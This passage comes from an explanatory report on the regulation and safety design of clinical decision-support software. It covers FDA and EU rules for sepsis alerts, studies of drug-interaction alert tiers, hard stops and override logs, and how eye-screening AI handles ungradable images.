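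On 6 January 2026 the FDA removed most of this language from Criterion 3. The National Law Review noted that some of it remained in at least one place, possibly by mistake. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January. The guidance's revision history lists a "minor correction" that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the earlier update.

The concern about time pressure has moved to Criterion 4. Under the current text, the FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet that criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The discussion of automation bias is now under Criterion 4 too, and covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Faruq and Deoras (2026), both of the FDA, confirmed in a presentation for industry, *Clinical Decision Support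 Software, Final Guidance*, that time pressure no longer counts under Criterion 3 but still counts under Criterion 4.

The move changes almost nothing for a sepsis alert. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. The agency says this software fails Criteria 3 and 4. The new tolerance could excuse its single output only if it met every other criterion, and it fails Criterion 4.

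Sepsis warnings leave varying amounts of time to act. Version 2 gave its correct warnings a median of 7.3 hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis at Michigan, but only 1.9 hours at Emory. A developer could argue from the Michigan figure that predicting sepsis isn't time-critical, since 7.3 hours is long enough to read an explanation, but the person who gets an alert can't know whether that case leaves as much time. Replacing the alarm with a daily risk list probably wouldn't keep the software from being a device either. The FDA also lists as a device software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital admission, partly because it supports time-critical decisions.

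A better explanation screen would not make a sepsis alert meet Criterion 4 either, since the FDA's objection is that nobody has time to read the explanation. For slower decisions, the FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and show which of the patient's data were missing. That may be enough for a borderline product to meet the criterion.

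Law firms disagree about how much the new guidance changes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, but its assessment also covers a new guidance on wellness products and the withdrawal of a 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Covington and Cooley are clearly right about sepsis tools. The change is larger for software that estimates long-term risk, because a developer may now be able to sell, without FDA review, a product that gives a single answer.

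The FDA has authorised at least one sepsis tool as a device. In 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore and put it in class II, the middle of its three classes. The guidance does not name Epic's model, and its examples are not rulings on particular products.

### The international grid

American law first asks whether software is a device at all. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that includes the FDA and the European Union, addressed the next question in 2014: how much risk does device software carry? Its grid combines the state of the patient with the significance of the information that the software provides. Category IV has the highest impact. (The two axes resemble decision consequence and model influence in the FDA's drug guidance.)

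| State of the patient | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A situation is critical if accurate and timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, as it is in sepsis. Information "drives" management if it helps staff spot early signs of a disease or guides the next test or treatment. It only "informs" management if it triggers no action in the near term. A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to examine the patient and take blood drives management in a critical situation, so it belongs in Category III.

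The manufacturer has some control over the category, which depends on the purpose it declares. If it claimed that the software diagnoses sepsis, the tool would move up to Category IV. If it described the score as background information, it could argue for Category II, although an overnight alarm is hard to describe that way. The grid, like the FDA's matrix for drug trials, does not include accuracy, so versions 1 and 2 of the Epic model would get the same category.

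### Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest), and Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

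Read literally, Rule 11 puts a sepsis tool in class III, because a patient may die if the tool misses the sepsis and a doctor sends them home. But almost any software used in serious illness could contribute to a death, so a literal reading would put products of very different risk in class III. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, therefore published guidance in 2019 that links Rule 11 to the IMDRF grid. In a critical situation, software that treats or diagnoses goes in class III, software that drives management goes in class IIb, and software that informs management goes in class IIa. On this reading, a sepsis alert, which drives management, is in class IIb.

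The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that prefers IIb should be ready to defend its choice. In both classes the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Most manufacturers of class I devices can declare conformity themselves.

Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review. The difference is greatest for software used in slower decisions, such as the long-term cardiovascular estimate in the FDA's examples. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements for that product, but Rule 11 puts it in at least class IIa, so its manufacturer needs a notified body.

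In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would lower the class of some software, according to the medtech chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). A tool that dropped to class I would generally no longer need a notified body, which would also affect its status under the AI Act.

### High-risk status and the Omnibus dates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies in addition to the MDR. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. The MDR is one of these laws, and it requires such an assessment for devices in class IIa or above. A sepsis model that learns from data and falls in one of those classes is therefore high-risk.

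Medical devices remain subject to these requirements, although for a time it looked as though they might escape most of them. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and industry pressed for exemptions. Machinery got one, but medical devices did not, as the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, acknowledged with regret in its statement *AI Act deal lands* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) treats the question as settled.

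The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems:

- Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or border control, must comply from 2 December 2027.
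- Medical devices and other products under Article 6(1) must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

Device manufacturers also got a more limited concession. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that some requirements of the AI Act will not apply where the MDR already gives equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must settle the details by 2 August 2027. Until then, a manufacturer can't be sure which of its existing MDR documents will satisfy both laws.

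The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to generally exclude functions that only assist users or improve efficiency. This is unlikely to help the maker of a sepsis tool, because software that is itself a medical device meets the first condition of Article 6(1) as a product, whether or not it is also a safety component of something else.

### Logs, oversight and the missing reason

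Four articles of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divide the work of logging and human oversight between the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the hospital that uses it).

| Article | Who must act | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events over its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
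| 14 | Provider | The design lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely |
| 19 | Provider | It keeps the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| 26 | Deployer | It assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months on the same terms |

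The FDA considers automation bias when deciding whether software is a device. Under the AI Act, the bias matters once a system is already classified as high-risk, because the provider must then design it so that overseers can remain aware of the bias. Experiments can test whether that awareness helps overseers catch more errors.

None of the four articles requires clinicians to record why they overrode an output. Article 14 requires that they be able to override it, and Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, without listing overrides among them. For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12 requires the log to identify the people who verified the results. Since legislators included that detail only for biometrics, it would be hard to read a duty to record names or reasons into the general rule.

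Article 12 can still reasonably be read to require some record of overrides. Its logs have to support monitoring of the system in use, and a provider that can't tell whether staff act on its alerts will struggle to detect some of the risks. This supports logging that someone dismissed an alert. The argument for logging the reason is weaker, because a person has to supply it and the software can't record it automatically. National law on medical records, or a hospital's own policy, may require more.

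The six-month minimum is also too short for some purposes, though it leaves plenty of time to investigate a single missed case, since sepsis usually becomes apparent within days. The Oregon Health & Science University data in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues span more than 17 months. A hospital that kept its scores only in the automatic logs and deleted them after six months could not repeat that evaluation or compare one winter with the next.

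The hospital would learn little about its sepsis alerts from an override log that didn't record reasons. Suppose nurses at Michigan dismiss 100 flags from version 2. Even if they dismiss them all without looking, about 87 of the dismissals will be correct, because only 13% of flags are correct. The hospital can later identify the other 13 patients from their diagnoses, but it won't know whether the nurses examined them and found nothing alarming, thought a doctor was already treating them, or had stopped reading the alerts. Each case would need a different remedy.

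## Drug-interaction alerts: tiers, hard stops and override reasons

Hospitals have logged overrides of drug-interaction alerts for decades, so they know far more about these than about overrides of sepsis alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks it against the drugs the patient already takes and warns the doctor if any pair is on a list of risky combinations. Experts maintain the list, and the software follows it without learning from data. It has the same controls as clinical AI: tiers, blocks and override logs.

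The main obstacle is alert fatigue. Clinicians who see too many alerts, most of them unimportant, start to overlook the important ones as well.

### Three tiers in Boston

Brigham and Women's Hospital introduced interaction alerts in 1996, and prescribers could override any of them by typing a reason. In 2001 Partners HealthCare, which ran the hospital, sorted the same list of interactions into three levels. Paterno (2006), in *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, counted the alerts that 31 Partners primary care practices received in a year.

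| Level | What the prescriber has to do | Share of 16,603 alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop one of the two drugs | 0.4% | Sildenafil with a nitrate for the heart |
| 2 | Stop one of them, or give a reason for keeping both | 22.7% | Warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole |
| 3 | Nothing (the warning appears on the prescribing screen) | 76.9% | Warfarin with aspirin |

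Level 1 is a hard stop, but the prescriber can order the new drug after agreeing to stop the old one. Partners reserved this level for pairs of drugs that nobody should ever take together, and Level 1 alerts appeared only 73 times in the year. More than three quarters of all alerts did not interrupt anyone. Prescribers accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts, meaning they removed one of the two drugs.

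*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One showed its alerts in tiers, with hard stops for the most severe, while the other showed all alerts the same way. The two hospitals generated 71,350 alerts over a year.

| Share of alerts accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
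|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate does not measure how carefully prescribers read the warnings, because the software accepted no other answer. Where the rate was 34%, prescribers were free to override alerts about the most dangerous combinations and did so about two times in three. The moderately severe alerts give the fairest comparison, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. The hospital with tiers had almost three times the acceptance rate for these alerts. Alert fatigue is a likely explanation, but Paterno and colleagues did not assign hospitals or doctors at random, so differences in staff, patients or software may account for some of the gap.

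In 2015 Brigham and Women's Hospital replaced its own outpatient record system with a commercial one that had no hard stops. Every interaction alert now interrupted the prescriber, and one click could dismiss a whole batch. Interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of the medium ones from 29.3% to 7.5%. The following March the hospital switched off the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Alert fatigue was therefore part of the problem, though apparently a smaller part than the design of the alerts. One design problem was that the new system showed its warnings when the doctor signed the order, after most of the ordering work was done.

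The reliability of a tier also depends on its severity ratings, which hospitals often buy from a commercial database. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compares such databases on the same 130 prescriptions. One database flagged 766 possible interactions and rated 45% of them as major. Another flagged 1,172 and rated 5.5% as major. If a hospital made every major interaction a hard stop, these prescriptions would trigger 343 hard stops with the first database and 64 with the second.

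### A block that delayed treatment

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole treats infections. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter". The interaction therefore seemed a good candidate for a block.

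Strom et al. (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to either the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened, or a "nearly hard stop". The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both interacting drugs. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

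Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block and to 13.5% of the 148 alerts in the control group. But four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The waits lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that it thought it unethical to leave the control group without it.

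At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts. They gave it to 111, so the block changed about 85 more orders, or about 21 for each of the four delays. Whether that justifies the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled. If one in 20 would have, the block prevented about four bleeds, but if the figure is one in 500, it probably prevented none. We can't tell from the main result, because it counts orders rather than bleeds.

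Another weakness of the ten-minute measure is that it counts an abandoned order as a success whether the patient needed the drug or was better off without it. A hospital that tracked only the acceptance rate would have seen a fourfold improvement and missed the delays, which the researchers found because they were watching for unintended effects.

The trial is a reason not to treat a block as the safe default, because leaving a serious infection or a clot untreated is also hazardous. A block lowers one risk and introduces another, and the designer has to estimate both. For the most dangerous pairs at Partners, the risk from blocking is small, since hardly anyone needs both drugs and the prescriber can choose which one to keep. But Strom said that some patients, such as those with HIV, sometimes need both warfarin and this antibiotic, and that about 300 patients a year at his hospitals received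 the combination. Partners had put the same pair in Level 2, where prescribers overrode 55% of the alerts for the double-strength tablet.

After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. This escalates the order instead of blocking it. It takes staff time, but the pharmacist can ask why the patient needs the drug. A hard stop is easier to defend when the combination is never right, the prescriber has another treatment available, and someone can lift the block within minutes. Even then, the hospital should check for patients who went without treatment.

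### What an override rate measures

Prescribers still override most medication alerts. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and an override rate of 98%. Between 2019 and 2021, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides at the hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

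Override rates are not always high. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode only 37% of 2,361 alerts about painkillers. These alerts were based on each patient's genetic test results, which may make them easier to believe.

The override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians override, whether or not they were right to do so. To estimate the share of overrides that were appropriate, reviewers have to judge a sample of them against the patients' charts. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger, Slight and colleagues, 2018) reports both figures for three years at one hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, nearly 340,000 in all, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

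The rates for individual types of alert varied widely around that average. Reviewers approved 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26% for warnings about the patient's age and 2% for those about poor kidney function. Trying to lower the override rate across the board would have meant pressing doctors to accept allergy warnings that they were right to dismiss. The hospital would do better to remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney alerts. It used an older, home-grown system, so the percentages may not carry over to other hospitals, but the pattern for allergies is not unique to it. Slight et al. (2016) found that clinicians overrode about four in five of more than 150,000 allergy warnings, and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate.

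### A thousand alerts

A high override rate can go with good care. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the rest, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it did not matter for that patient. Suppose an invented hospital has 1,000 alerts, and 90 of them call for a change in the prescription. The table compares three groups of doctors there.

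| | Careful | Clicking at random | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 900 | 900 | 700 |
| Needed changes made | 80 of 90 | 9 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Needed changes missed | 10 | 81 | 60 |
| Unneeded changes made | 20 | 91 | 270 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 99% | 91% | 91% |

The careful doctors and the random clickers both override 90% of alerts, but the random clickers miss eight times as many needed changes. The compliant doctors miss 60 of the 90 needed changes and alter 270 prescriptions that were fine, yet they would look best on a dashboard because they have the lowest override rate. Some of their unneeded changes may delay treatment, as the block did in Philadelphia.

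The share of appropriate overrides is a better measure, but as with the dismissed sepsis flags, doctors who don't read the alerts still score well (91% here). The most useful figure is the share of needed changes that doctors made, which is 89% for the careful group and 10% for the random one. To calculate it, the hospital has to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, but most of the reviews described here looked only at overrides.

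The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined Level 2 interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, where prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. A panel reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate. It counted all overrides for some classes of drug combination as inappropriate, including pairs that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, so a more lenient panel could have reached a higher figure. The sample also provides little evidence about the other prescribers, who overrode less often.

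### Reasons as promises

Partners required prescribers who overrode a Level 2 alert to choose a reason from a short list or type something. In the sample that Slight and colleagues reviewed, the most common choice was "will monitor as recommended" (44%). The European AI Act does not require clinicians to record why they override an output.

The reviewers then checked the charts to see whether the monitoring took place. For a patient on warfarin, for example, they looked for a clotting test within three weeks. Even among overrides that they considered appropriate, the results were poor:

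| Reason chosen | Overrides checked | Share that the chart confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 36% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | 78 | 81% |

The first two reasons are promises to act, and the software did nothing to ensure that anyone kept them. The log therefore records an intention, whereas in the hypothetical detector example it recorded a reversal the reviewer had already made. A hospital that counted "will monitor" as a control and lowered its estimate of residual risk would be relying on a test that nearly two in three patients did not get.

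Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found the same weakness in the lists of override reasons. Many of the reasons referred to a later step, such as a lower dose or a blood test, that the prescriber then had to remember. Some left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the reason. They suggest letting the prescriber take the step from within the alert. If choosing "will monitor" also ordered the test, prescribers would be less likely to give that reason and then forget the test.

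Prescribers can also avoid giving a reason. In the Boston sample that Slight and colleagues reviewed, prescribers chose "other" 98 times and added an explanation only 18 times. A compulsory text box might not help, because a doctor in a hurry can type anything to close the window.

A doctor who leaves the reason box empty may still have had a reason. For 70 of the 80 unexplained overrides, the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes, often that the patient had taken both drugs together before.

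### Finding broken rules in angry comments

A major advantage of free text over a list is that clinicians can use it to complain about alerts. A student at Partners who was reading override comments for another purpose noticed that some clinicians sounded annoyed. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then investigated whether the complaints were justified.

They looked at rules that remind or warn clinicians about many aspects of care, not only drug interactions. Over nearly two years, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those had at least ten comments. For each of the 120, they read up to 50 comments and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it should not have, and improvable if it did not account for an important fact in the chart.

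Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and another 13 could be improved. Together these make up more than a quarter of all the rules in use, and the true share may be higher, because nobody examined the 162 rules with few or no comments. Three of the faults show what the comments revealed:

- A rule warned of low potassium in patients on digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" in place of a number. After the repair, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.
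- Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, because the software filed carvedilol under a different class of drug. One doctor wrote "you are stupid".
- A third rule asked for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, including those who only used it as eye drops.

The researchers also tried to rank the rules automatically, so that a hospital with little time could start with the worst. Ranking by the number of comments per alert did worse than chance: only 8 of the top 20 rules had a fault, compared with about 12 expected from a random choice. When the researchers ranked the rules using a list of words and punctuation that suggest irritation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. With a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple form of machine learning that they trained on comments labelled by hand, 17 were. One more faulty rule hardly justified the labelling, and the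 comments averaged only 25 characters, so Partners decided to have its staff read all of them every day, with the irritated ones highlighted.

This is probably the best use of an override log in the literature on prescribing alerts. It works even if some clinicians don't give honest reasons, because a handful of specific complaints is enough to start an investigation. It also treats an override as possible evidence of a software fault. The doctors who dismissed the carvedilol alert were correcting the software, and retraining them would have left the fault in place. The method can't find a rule that fails to fire when it should, because clinicians only leave override comments on alerts that appear.

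Later work suggests that some alerts are faulty even when their facts are correct. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that fires when a doctor starts to check a new patient's home medicines before the pharmacist has finished. The doctor overrides it because it comes at the wrong time.

### Filtering alerts

Hospitals can also try to remove false alerts before anyone sees them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* discusses patients with a recorded allergy to a drug they have tolerated. It notes that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts too.

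A machine-learning filter could go further and hide every alert that it predicts clinicians will override. The hospital's own override logs, though the obvious training data, are unreliable. A filter could learn which alerts matter from the careful doctors in the example above, but it would learn nothing from the random clickers. If trained on logs from the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, it might learn to hide the kidney warnings that doctors were wrong to ignore. Labels from chart review are much safer, but a reviewer has to spend time on each one.

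Even a good filter may spare doctors interruptions without making patients safer. Suppose it hides 600 of the 1,000 alerts, including 6 of the 90 that call for a change. Because a larger share of the remaining alerts is worth reading, the careful doctors make 95% of the 84 changes still flagged, up from 89% of the original 90. That is about 80 changes, the same as before, though the 600 fewer interruptions are still a benefit. The six hidden alerts that called for a change will leave no override in the log, so the hospital should record what the filter suppresses and review a sample.

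### What the log leaves out

An override log stops when the clinician overrides the alert, so the hospital has to link it to later test results and diagnoses to learn whether the patient bled. Bleeding doesn't prove that the override was wrong, because the patient might have bled anyway. The record of the override may also be incomplete. The study behind the 2023 figures compared 65 overridden alerts with the patients' charts and could match only 88%, because some of the alerts were missing from the chart.

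Clinicians may also fear that the hospital will use the log against them. This is understandable, since the Partners log identified each prescriber, and Slight and colleagues used it, for research, to pick out the 62 with the highest override rates. A manager or lawyer could do the same. Doctors who expect this have good reason to choose the option that sounds most responsible, usually "will monitor", and to keep complaints about the software to themselves. The hospital would then lose the comments that reveal faulty alert rules.

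Ranking doctors by override rate would also be unfair. For the genetic painkiller alerts, the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The two specialties see different patients, and clinicians were more likely to override when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. A hospital that wants clinicians to give honest reasons could keep names out of its routine reports and open individual override records only when a patient may have been harmed.

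## Eye-screening software and insulin pumps: what happens when the device cannot decide

A doctor who sees a drug-interaction alert can decide what to do about it, but some autonomous devices operate without a doctor to make such decisions. Eye-screening software reads photographs of the retina in clinics that have no eye specialist, and an automated insulin pump adjusts doses while its user is at work or asleep. The manufacturer has to choose in advance what the device does when a photograph is too blurred to read or the pump stops receiving glucose readings.

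The screening software can refer the patient to a clinician, and diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly enough for the patient to wait. A pump must either keep dosing without current information or stop. Stopping is also a dosing decision, because a person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin all the time. Either device's default can cause harm, because the patient may never reach the clinician and the pump may deliver the wrong dose all night.

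### Refer, rescreen or insufficient quality

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The system in the trial, IDx-DR, brings the examination into the primary care office. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

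A staff member photographs each retina twice. One algorithm checks the four images for focus, exposure, colour and coverage. If the quality is sufficient, another algorithm looks for bleeding and other signs of disease. It returns "refer to an eye care professional" if it finds more than mild retinopathy, and "rescreen in 12 months" if not (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

If the image quality is insufficient, the operator tries again. In the trial, after three failed attempts, operators widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times. The final output was "insufficient quality" only if those attempts also failed.

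The FDA's decision summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, tells clinics to immediately retest patients without a result or refer them to an eye specialist. It warns that a patient without a result even after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract. The fail-safe default is therefore a referral, but the software can't ensure that the patient goes. ISO 14971 ranks such instructions as the weakest type of control.

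### What the pivotal trial counted

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites in 2017. The operators, who had never photographed an eye before, received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them as the reference standard. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial, but an independent contractor kept the company away from the system and the results until the data were final.

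The reading centre graded 852 participants, and 819 of them (96.1%) got a result from IDx-DR. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. (Abràmoff and colleagues' headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, include a statistical adjustment, because they had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients.)

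These figures exclude the 33 participants whose image quality was insufficient, ten of whom had the disease. Sensitivity and specificity across all participants depend on what the clinic does with those 33.

| What happens to the 33 patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| They are left out, as in the published figures | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| The clinic refers none of them | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |
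| The clinic refers all of them | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

If the clinic refers none of the 33 participants with insufficient-quality images, sensitivity falls below Abràmoff and colleagues' target of 85%. If it refers them all, sensitivity is slightly higher than the published figure, but 23 of the appointments are unnecessary. The FDA's summary lists 38 such participants, but it also gives ten with disease, so the sensitivities would be the same.

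On these numbers, referral is the right default for patients without a result. Of the 581 people the software told to come back in a year, 25 (4%) had the disease, compared with 10 of the 33 (30%) who got no result. A receptionist who files "insufficient quality" with the negative results would send home some of the patients most in need of an examination.

The software's ordinary misses were less alarming, because it flagged every participant whose retinopathy was beyond the lower part of the moderate range. The FDA adds in its summary that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed, but that helps only patients who come back.

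### A hospital where a third of patients got no result

The 96% in the trial depended on repeated attempts and eye drops. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops, and only 65% had four usable photographs on the first try.

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the software on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. Staff did not dilate pupils and could not retake images the software had rejected. The researchers wanted to imitate a busy clinic with no eye specialist present, where eye drops carry a small risk of a sudden rise in eye pressure.

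Only 555 patients (63.4%) got a result. The software rejected the images of 228 (26.1%), and staff could not get a full set of images from the remaining 92 (10.5%).

The third of patients without results were older, with a mean age above 60 compared with 46 for those with a result, and had smaller pupils. More worryingly, they often had the worst disease. Staff failed to photograph 37% of the 63 patients who had severe retinopathy in the left eye. A sensitivity calculated only from usable images omits these patients. Hunfeld and colleagues found a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe retinopathy when they counted only patients with a result, and it fell substantially when they included everyone.

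The default also creates a lot of work. The European version of the software grades retinopathy as none, mild, moderate or severe, and it graded 152 patients as moderate or severe. If the hospital referred those patients and everyone without a result, it would refer 472 of 875 patients, or 54%. Two thirds of the referrals would be for missing results rather than signs of disease. In the American trial, the same policy would have meant referring 32% of patients.

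The hospital is an unusual setting because its patients were sicker than those in primary care and some had already been treated for retinopathy, which puts them outside the American indications for IDx-DR. The ban on retakes also made the results worse. The share of unusable images depends partly on the operator. A medical student had 47% of images rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. A clinic can therefore reduce the number of missing results with practice, retakes and, where it is safe, eye drops, but the number will probably rise again when trained staff leave.

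### Thai clinics and the cost of a referral

Google tested a similar system with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves, then sent them to an ophthalmologist for review. The software was supposed to give an answer on the spot, but it rejected about a fifth of the images. The protocol required those patients to see a specialist elsewhere.

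NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that poor lighting in some clinics produced images the software could not grade, and that slow internet connections delayed the results. It also reports that a referral could mean a long journey, and that some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

If a cautious default, such as referring every patient with a poor image, makes nurses steer patients away from screening, some people with retinopathy will never be photographed and will be missing from the software's accuracy figures. In this respect the Thai referrals resemble the warfarin block in Philadelphia, which protected some patients and delayed treatment for others.

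According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the company later changed the protocol so that eye specialists would review the ungradable images before anyone had to travel. In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral. That figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because their images were ungradable.

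### When software should hand over

Software can abstain when an image is poor, and also when the image is clear but the diagnosis is doubtful. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A system should hand a case over for review when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from reviewing it.

In screening, missed disease is worse than an unnecessary referral, so the two errors need separate costs. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, M the cost of missing it, F the cost of an unnecessary referral and R the cost of a review by a specialist. A negative result has an expected cost of p × M, and a referral has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The software should hand over if the cheaper of these still costs more than the review:

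min[p × M, (1 − p) × F] > R

Suppose missing the disease carries a penalty of 100 points, an unnecessary trip to the hospital 10, and a remote review of the image by a specialist 2. If a patient has a 1% probability of disease, a negative result has an expected penalty of 1, which is lower than the penalty for review, so the software should report a negative result. At 10%, the expected penalty is 10 for a negative result and 9 for a referral, so the software should send the image to the specialist. At 90%, the expected penalty for a referral is only 1, so the software should refer the patient directly.

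| Cost of a review | Probability of disease at which the software should hand over |
|---|---|
| 2 | Between 2% and 80% |
| 6 | Between 6% and 40% |
| 10 | None |

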